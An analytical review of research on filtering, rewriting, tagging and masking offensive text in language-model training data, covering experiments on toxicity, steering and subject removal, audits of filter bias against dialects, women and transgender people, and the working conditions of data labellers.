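The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on ordinary web text. Maini and colleagues say this is because it had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. This fits the experiment that added 4chan posts to a clean corpus, where some exposure to abuse made models easier to correct. But a five-point gap in one comparison is modest evidence, and the safest pages may also differ from the rest in subject and style.

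The improvements lower in the table are large, but they don't all come from removing offensive text. The refusals and ethical articles are in effect safety training, which the model receives earlier and in much larger amounts than usual. A fair test of rewriting alone would compare rewritten with ordinary web text, adding the same refusals and articles to both. The last improvement probably also depends on discarding continuations as the model writes, a step that anyone running their own copy can skip. Using the markers only in post-training left the rate at around 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that late tagging works less well.

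These tests involve requests for help with activities such as hacking, fraud and harassment. They don't measure how often a model insults people or produces slurs without being asked. A model could refuse to write malware and still make a racist remark in a story, so the table is only indirect evidence about offensive text.

The measures did not noticeably reduce performance on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Maini and colleagues give differing accounts of whether the measures led to more refusals of harmless requests. They mention a modest increase in their introduction, but in their results section they report no apparent increase in a test of 300 such requests.

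### When to start, and whether the effect lasts

Sam and colleagues trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each and varied when these measures began. One model had them throughout, one after the first 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never. The researchers trained each model only on safe text until the measures began.

The best time to introduce the measures depended on how people would use the model. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest results before fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on maths problems, starting after 20% was best, and starting at the beginning was better than waiting until 60%. This suggests that later training weakens measures more easily if they were introduced late, as in the tagging experiments. When a program discarded risky continuations as the model wrote, starting at the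 beginning was best both before and after the maths training, presumably because the model had trained with the warning marker for longer.

The result was different for deliberate attacks, in which an algorithm searched for a string of characters that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. The starting point made no noticeable difference to the attacks' success with ordinary generation, but when risky continuations were discarded, the models that had started after 20% or 60% were much harder to attack than the other two.

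Training on safe text alone also seems to have reduced factual knowledge. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model with the measures from the beginning. Their averages over seven tests were much closer (36.1% and 37.2%), so the training may have reduced factual knowledge specifically rather than general ability.

Starting earlier also means more rewritten text and more refusals, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material didn't consistently produce better results, so quantity can't be the only explanation. Their comparison also has no model trained on ordinary web text, so it helps a developer choose between safety measures but doesn't show how much each one improves on doing nothing.

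A study of image generators found similar limits to deletion. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on collections with different shares of unsafe images and tested it mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. With no flagged images in training, 16.6% of its pictures were still unsafe, compared with 26.4% when flagged images made up 9.6% of the collection. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%, possibly because the model could combine harmless elements into a harmful scene. Further training on entirely safe images raised the 16.6% rate by 8.7 points. The share of unsafe training images strongly affected nudity and sexual content but had no clear effect on hateful pictures, which depend more on context. Language models may differ, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model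 can produce only what is in its training data.

### The missing experiment

The finding most likely to hold for larger base models is that deleting toxic text reduces toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues found this using Perspective, Korbak and colleagues found it using Detoxify in models one-twelfth the size, and the image study found something similar. The evidence on the drawbacks of filtering is weaker, because only the BabyLM study separated the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing text in general. The evidence on whether the reduction lasts through later training comes mainly from two studies by overlapping teams, which used the same model size and the same maths problems for that training.

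Any of these results could change at a larger scale. The largest language models in these experiments were trained on 600 billion tokens, about a tenth of what Olmo 3's base model used. A larger model might learn abusive language from the few examples a filter misses, which would make deletion less effective. It might also be better at filling the gaps that deletion leaves. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models' weakness at recognising a deleted subject shrank as the models grew, but the subject they deleted was medicine, not offensive content.

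Nobody has published an experiment with models of current size that would settle this. It would start with one web crawl and train a separate model on each of five versions:

- the crawl as it is
- the crawl without its offensive passages
- the crawl without an equal amount of harmless text from similar pages
- the crawl with the offensive passages rewritten
- the crawl with the offensive passages tagged

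All five models would then go through identical post-training. The researchers would measure abusive output in everyday use, under deliberate provocation, and after fine-tuning on harmless data. People, or at least a detector not used in the filtering, would have to judge the output.

Training a leading model five times would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead train all five versions at three or four smaller sizes, repeat the cheapest runs to see how much results vary by chance, and check whether the differences between versions grow or shrink with size. If the differences held steady, the developer could test whether they persist in large models by training just two, one on the untouched crawl and one on the treatment that had worked best.

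## Whether a model must see offensive text to recognise and avoid it

A small language model gets better at recognising abuse if its training text contains some. It is much less certain that this makes the finished model less abusive, because the main evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters and from an unusually vicious source of text. A model also seems able to learn to recognise abuse from abusive text without being trained to write it.

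The argument for keeping such text predates the experiments. In *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), Jeff Wu considered a user who asks a model for an essay defending a racist thesis. A model trained without racist documents might still piece the essay together from other text. Wu preferred to leave the documents in and then train the model to argue against the thesis. He also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model could infer the point of a racist essay without having read one. He offered these as intuitions, without experiments to support them.

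### Crowded directions

Li and colleagues' account of overlapping directions inside a model offers a possible mechanism. To measure the overlap, they compare the direction of one concept, or "feature", with every other feature's and keep the closest match. They call the result the feature's entanglement:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*.

Each *v* has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others, and 1 for a direction that coincides with another. Li and colleagues ignore the product's sign because opposite directions interfere too. If toxicity and slang have an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model one step along the toxicity direction also moves it 0.8 of a step along the slang direction.

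With *N* features in *M* dimensions, and more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. A geometrical result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

max *E*ᵢ ≥ √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / (11 × 4)) = √0.182, or about 0.43. Reaching that minimum would require perfectly even spacing, which is impossible for 12 directions in four dimensions. The best possible arrangement gives 0.5.

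Those numbers come from a toy network that Li and colleagues built, with four layers and four dimensions. They trained it on data from three generators, each producing four sequences of its own from the same four symbols, which made 12 features. They made one generator rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the network ten times on each mix. Features of ordinary frequency had an entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. The rare generator's features were more entangled when it supplied little of the data, and their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as its share grew.

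A real model has far more room for its features. However many it has, the formula never gives more than 1/√*M*, which is about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues report for their larger models. The formula alone gives little reason to expect toxicity to overlap heavily with other features. It may still do so, as the toy features did, but only experiments on real models can show whether it does.

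### Training on 4chan

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an earlier and much smaller relative of Olmo 3, on C4 with posts from 4chan added. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mix. Every mix contained the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, so a loss of clean text can't explain any differences between the models.

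They first used probes to test how well the models represented toxicity internally. A probe is a simple classifier that works from a model's internal numbers instead of its output. They fitted one to each attention head (a small component that relates words in a passage to one another) to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a test set about demographic groups. On average, the probes were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and those are the heads a developer would adjust to make the output less toxic.

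By the paper's count, about 6 of the 50 tokens closest to the clean model's toxicity direction were toxic, compared with about 11 for the model trained with 4chan data. But the clean model's list also includes "Gay", and the other list includes "Jew" and "Jews". The direction may partly represent the groups that people abuse. If so, suppressing it could make a model worse at discussing those groups.

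When the researchers asked the models directly whether statements were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with 4chan's share of the training data. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering weakens toxicity identification. General knowledge hardly changed. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

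The researchers then corrected the models, mainly by steering, which meant shifting 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generated text. Without steering, toxicity rose as 4chan's share of the training text increased to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until that share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower numbers are better throughout.

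| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
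| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

### How much of the gain survives a fair comparison

Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest toxicity in the table but left it much worse at predicting ordinary text. A loss of 3.23 is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with about 14 for a loss of 2.62.

A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model was slightly less toxic (13.3 against 14.3), but on ToxiGen the 4chan model was much less toxic (8.2 against 19.8). However, the probes were also trained on ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, as seems likely, the ToxiGen result is weaker evidence about other kinds of text.

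The table also fits the proposed mechanism poorly. If 4chan text made the toxicity direction less entangled, steering should have done less damage to the model's other abilities. Yet strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by only 0.28 in the clean one. The same setting may steer the 4chan model more strongly, so the result doesn't refute the mechanism. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network and relied on probe accuracy for Olmo-1B, which could improve for other reasons.

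The paper's results with ordinary post-training are better evidence, partly because such training is closer to what chatbot developers do. Training on examples of good answers helped the 4chan model only a little more than the clean one, leaving toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts at 28.0 for the clean model and 25.8 for the 10% model. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, toxicity was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the 10% model, and their losses were almost equal. This is the strongest result in the paper, and it doesn't depend on steering.

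The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an algorithm that searches for ways around a model's defences succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

Developers can also reduce toxicity without adding toxic text to the training data. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, did this with ordinary base models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their program makes small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, uses a toxicity classifier to find which changes lead to milder text, and adjusts those numbers a few times based on the results. This takes extra computation for every prompt, and the classifier's mistakes affect the output. But it doesn't require a well-separated toxicity direction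 inside the model, so the value of adding 4chan posts depends on which correction method a developer plans to use.

### Whether ordinary corpora should go unfiltered

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they say they give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text. They tested adding a large amount of abuse to an already filtered corpus, rather than leaving an ordinary crawl unfiltered. Mendu and colleagues classed only about 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as promoting hate or violence, so a developer would have to seek out abuse to reach 10%.

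The clean model's training data, C4, also contained some toxic text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the choice most developers face, between a corpus with very little abuse and one with slightly more. Smaller additions may still help, since 5% 4chan data with preference training produced more than half the improvement on RealToxicityPrompts that 10% did.

4chan posts also have a recognisable style, and a model might learn to separate that style from normal writing without getting much better at detecting a polite argument for excluding immigrants. Training on a mixture of hostile comments, propaganda and harassment from many sites would be a better test.

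The size of the training corpus could change the answer too. At 10%, the model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If 0.2% of a 5.9-trillion-token corpus were hateful, it would contain about 12 billion hateful tokens, several times as many. A model trained on a corpus that large may see enough abuse to recognise and avoid it even after filtering, but perhaps only if the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. The toy experiment varied the rare generator's share of the data, so it can't separate the two effects.

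Li and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call 25% exaggerated and advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Caution matters most for developers who release base models, since the uncorrected 10% model scored about 50% higher for toxicity than the clean one on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Removing a subject

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge rather than abuse in their experiment. They used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

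Medical text is often mixed with other text in the same document. In one study's corpus, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The study's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the rest.

Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label single tokens. They then either replaced each medical token with a blank marker (*removal*) or left it in the text but didn't train the model to predict it (*loss masking*). Removal had a much larger effect than deleting documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one 7,000th of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, and about one 30th to match the largest model trained with document filtering.

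The researchers then trained chat versions of the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

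Their explanation is that a model trained without medical text can use unfamiliarity as a signal. To refuse a question about a catheter, it only has to distinguish words it has learned to use from words it hasn't. Document filtering would weaken this signal if the remaining documents still contained medical words, which may be why the method performed badly.

Offensive language provides no such signal, because most of it consists of ordinary words. Training data with nothing hateful in it will still include "vermin" on pest-control pages. To recognise the word as an insult when someone applies it to an ethnic group, a model has to learn what the combination means, and examples of such insults are an obvious way to teach it. Rathi and Radford point out that their result is therefore compatible with earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at identifying toxicity.

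They also used probes to test this explanation on smaller models. Models trained with token filtering could distinguish medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease.

That may be enough for weapons knowledge if the developer accepts that the model will refuse the whole subject, but it isn't enough for abusive language. A useful model should refuse to write a slur aimed at someone, but it should summarise a court judgment that quotes the slur and help a warehouse worker whose manager said it. A coarse detector would miss the difference between these requests because they all involve the same word.

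Contrary to Wu's prediction, filtering out medicine became more effective as models grew. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method that confines a subject to a removable part of the network. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. The method matched filtering at seven model sizes up to 5 billion parameters, and removing the part had a larger effect in larger models. Anthropic warns that some abilities may overlap too much with general knowledge to separate cleanly. Abuse seems a likely example, since it shares most of its words and grammar with everyday conversation.

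O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without dangerous biological knowledge could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. This limit of filtering would matter more for abuse, because anyone can paste a few insults into a prompt and ask for more, whereas a weapons manual is harder to obtain.

### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Training usually teaches a model both to understand a passage and to produce one like it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with loss masking in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Suppose a document reads, "He called her a [slur], and the moderator banned him." The whole sentence stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict the slur. It is still trained to predict the moderator's response, and representing some of the slur's meaning helps it do that.

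Rathi and Radford used essentially the same technique to remove a model's medical ability, so any medical understanding that remained was a drawback. With toxicity, the model is meant to understand the offensive material.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the last 4 billion tokens of Olmo-1B's training. About 5% of that text came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They masked the sentences that a classifier scored as definitely or possibly toxic, and compared this with ordinary training on the same documents. They repeated each version three times. They then used probes on public comments to test whether the models recognised toxic text, and RealToxicityPrompts to test whether they generated it.

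The model trained in the ordinary way wrote significantly more toxic text than any of the others. The masked model wrote less of it and recognised toxicity better. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the gain can't have come simply from more forum language. The advantage persisted after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. Adding more toxic text to the training data improved recognition further, and raised toxic output much less than it did under ordinary training.

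They also tried penalising the model for predicting clearly toxic words. This worked too, but made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, probably because the penalty discouraged forum language in general. Masking seems safer. If the classifier flags a harmless sentence by mistake, the model can still read it and learn from the text that follows, whereas deletion would remove the sentence.

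These results don't show how masking would work throughout training, since the models were trained on the added toxic text only near the end. The method also depends on choosing the right words to mask. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by estimating which training tokens push a model towards toxic output, then suppresses their influence. These tokens need not look offensive, so this could catch some that an ordinary classifier would miss. A model with 7.5 times fewer parameters can make the estimates, which reduces the computation needed.

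Results from Sam and colleagues suggest that a model can also learn to recognise harmful subjects from rewritten text that explains them. They trained their models on more than 20 times as many tokens as were used for the models in the 4chan experiment. Probes separated safe from harmful web pages more cleanly in the models that had received rewritten harmful pages and refusals earlier in training, especially when the training text also included warning markers. Sam and colleagues didn't test this with raw abuse. But an explanation of a lynching is written in a different voice from a post that celebrates one, and a model may still need examples of such posts to recognise that voice.

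### What would settle the matter

No one appears to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment on a substantially larger model. A useful replication would vary the share of abusive text and the total amount separately. One model might be trained on 2 billion abusive tokens in a corpus of 20 billion, and another on the same 2 billion in a corpus of 200 billion. If both were equally easy to correct, the amount would matter more than the share, and the largest developers could probably filter heavily without losing the benefit. The abusive text should come from many sites, and some runs should use shares below 5%, which are typical of real corpora.

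The most important experiment would compare ordinary training on abusive text with masked training on the same text. After identical post-training, researchers would compare the toxic output of models that were equally good at ordinary tasks. They would also test whether the models could distinguish between paired passages containing the same slur, one using it against someone and the other quoting it in a complaint or a judgment. If the masked models did as well on both tests, developers would have little reason to train any model to write abuse, even if it needs to read some.

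Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether larger models need less abusive text in their training data. If the best share fell towards zero, Li and colleagues' result would apply mainly to small models. If the share stayed at several per cent, even developers who now filter only lightly would have to consider adding abusive text on purpose.

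## Whose words and lives the filters remove

Every filter removes some harmless text, and these mistakes affect some groups more than others. Audits since 2021 have found that word lists remove more writing in minority dialects and more sentences about women. Quality filters cause the largest losses, though, and they remove more mentions of men.

### Dialects and identities in C4

A web page seldom gives its author's race, and Dodge and colleagues considered it unethical to guess. They measured dialect instead, using a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census figures on race. The program estimates how closely a text resembles African American, Hispanic-aligned, white-aligned or other English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most likely dialect category.

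C4's word list removed 42% of the African American English documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. One likely reason is that the list includes a spelling of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. After filtering, 97.8% of C4 was white-aligned and 0.07% was African American English.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for words about gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal. In a small sample of removed documents, most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

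Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the dialect count with the same program in *Data Caricatures*, and their totals imply that the list removed 37% of the African American English documents. Three native speakers trained in linguistics then read 1,054 of the texts that the program had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program rated 50–60% likely to be African American English, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

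The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that the program associates with Black Americans, and many of those pages aren't in the dialect. The bias is probably still real, because a second program searched for grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were less common after filtering.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on lightly filtered web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. But they selected the texts with the same program, using a probability cutoff of 80%, and the native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts selected that way. Some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms.

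The dialect text that survives in C4 often doesn't reflect how people speak. Speakers of the dialect thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of it. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed with one another on this no more often than expected by chance.

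### Effects on the finished model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether making a model less toxic also makes it worse at minority dialects. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One fine-tuned the model on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic words as it generated text, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

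They measured the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, on harmless tweets. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English, so a difference in subject can't explain the results. The ordinary model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the white-aligned ones. Under the strongest steering, it was almost 400 times as high.

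That figure comes from an extreme setting of one method. The other steering method, at its usual setting, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweet openings. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the opening was in African American English.

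Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train the detoxification methods. Labellers unfamiliar with a dialect may mistake it for abuse. Abuse is also often aimed at minorities, so a program trained on these comments can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Stronger detoxification then steers the model further away from the dialect and mentions of the group, as well as from abuse.

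None of the four methods changed what GPT-2 learned in pretraining, so the study is only indirect evidence about filtering a corpus. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering more directly by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents with high Perspective scores. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. When the models continued harmless openings 25 times each, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the openings, compared with 17% for the most heavily filtered model.

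Detoxification also reduced the models' coverage of text about marginalised groups or in their dialects more than their coverage of other text. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so lowering the scores further might bring little benefit. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and a model trained on far more text in every dialect might lose less coverage.

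### Counting the people named in removed text

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at whom the removed text was about, whereas dialect is a clue to who wrote it. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. The database, built mainly from Wikidata, records gender, birthplace and occupation. They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group disappeared. Their "post-colonial" groups also include some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

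| | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions per sample | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| **Share removed by:** | | | | |
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
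| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women more underrepresented. The effect is small but fairly consistent in direction, although Perspective shows hardly any difference. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by these figures, 21.2% after C4's word list. The Reddit-based quality filter would have raised their share to 24.7%. Using both filters would probably make women a slightly larger share of the people named than in the original crawl.

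The quality filters' removal of men isn't a side effect of removing abuse. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that word lists or classifiers had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of what was left.

A change in women's share also doesn't show which women the filters remove. Among Western women, the word lists and classifiers removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, though it isn't one of that group's five most common occupations in the samples. Some of the removed pages were presumably pornography, which the word list is meant to catch, but the list would remove an interview about working conditions just as readily. The word lists' most common matches suggest other mistakes. They include "dick", which is also a man's name, for C4's list and "married to" for Hatebase.

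The count covers only people well known enough to have an entry in the database, so it would miss the warehouse worker and the manager. It also covers the people written about, not the writers. *AboutMe* (2024) studies writers more directly, using their descriptions of themselves on their own websites. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary of the paper, filters meant to select a language can exclude people who write non-standard varieties of English.

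### Flag rates for transgender people and women

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published a broader audit using sentences from the same Common Crawl archive. They tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts or answers while people use it. For each group, the table gives the share of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

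| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT, a classifier for abuse | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
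| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. Among the filters, only C4's word list shows a large gap for transgender people or women. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The three guardrails all show clear gaps, even though different organisations built them around different definitions of harm. Their results matched those of C4's word list more closely than those of the other filters, so sexual vocabulary may explain much of the pattern.

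The rates are also much higher than they would be on ordinary web text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, the same word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions. The audit's rates are higher because, according to the paper, the researchers calculated them only among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That description doesn't quite fit the figures, because the four filters' rates for each group would then add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender people they add up to 77%.

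Selecting the sentences this way can create a gap between groups or hide one. Suppose the four filters together flag 200 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 400 of 10,000 about another. If the word list flagged 77% of those 200 and 48.5% of the 400, it flagged 154 sentences about the first group and 194 about the second, so the first group would have lost fewer sentences to the word list despite its higher rate.

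The benchmark is a useful check on the result for women, because it included all mentions and the word list still removed mentions of women more often. The transgender result has no such check, so although it may well be right, it should be recalculated on an unfiltered sample.

The most extreme rates in the audit are for Central Americans. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% seem more likely to come from one kind of page repeated many times, perhaps sexual advertising, than from a general tendency to flag mentions of the region. Reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably show which explanation is right.

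### How much flagged text people would keep

The two students who read 500 of the audit's sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept describes a film's characters, including an African American drag queen. Another, which Dolma's classifier flagged, explains how doctors examine warts.

Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. When two systems disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a sample with many such cases makes the systems look worse than they would on ordinary text. The 88.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong across a crawl. A high figure is still plausible there, because offensive text is rare.

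The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46, compared with 0.77 for Mendu and colleagues' specialists. Their reasons show why some cases were hard. They would have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but removed another escort's advertisement because it sexualised women by race. Across the sample, the most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences), followed by the concern that removing it would lose a political viewpoint (54). As the paper acknowledges, a larger and more varied group of readers might have weighed these reasons differently.

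### Abuse that filters leave in

Supporters of filtering can reply that abuse left in a corpus also harms these groups. In Dodge and colleagues' sample, much of the removed text mentioning "lesbian" was pornographic or offensive, and a model that learned about lesbians mainly from such pages would represent them poorly. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list removed many texts that native speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate. Stranisci and colleagues share some of this concern, and warn that people might misuse their findings to argue against hate speech laws.

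The reply is a good argument for removing abuse but a weak defence of the audited filters, which also miss a lot of it. MD-Judge classed 2,948 sentences as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group although none of the four filters had flagged them. A filter can remove too much text about a group and still leave in much of the abuse against it, so a more accurate filter could address both problems. Lowering an existing filter's threshold would catch more abuse but also remove more harmless text about the group.

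The simplest remedy is to test a filter on different groups' text before using it. The developers of Dolma checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception to normal practice. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing such flag rates with every word list. This would take little effort, but developers would also have to publish how they chose the test sentences, as the trouble with Stranisci and colleagues' own rates shows.

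Better labels would address the cause Xu and colleagues identified, but they would cost more. Researchers have also tried to train fair classifiers from biased labels, but in 2021 Xu and colleagues considered even the best of these methods far from perfect. Developers can also detect toxic text without deleting it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Llama 3 did this and used the results at a later stage of building the model.

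Involving the people concerned might help decide difficult cases, but they won't all want the same thing, as the native speakers' disagreement over stereotypes shows. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more dialect text without the speakers' consent could threaten their privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in white-aligned English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without writing in it.

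None of these audits involved training a model on a corpus built with a corrected filter, so they can show that correcting a filter would keep more of a group's text, but not whether the model would serve that group better.

### The people who label offensive text

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have read and labelled. Perrigo (2023) described this work at Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, in the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT, and confirmed that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

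About three dozen people did the labelling, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Perrigo, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 covered salaries, infrastructure and other costs.

Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long, and a labeller doing 250 a shift would have just over two minutes for each. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said that the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

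The labellers also had to decide how other people's definitions applied to difficult cases. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether an erotic story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect illegal images in a separate project, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Employees said managers had also mentioned TIME's earlier report on Sama's work for Facebook. The cancellation spared the labellers further exposure, but most moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. In January 2023, Sama announced it would stop all text labelling and content moderation by March, which eliminated about 200 more jobs in Nairobi.

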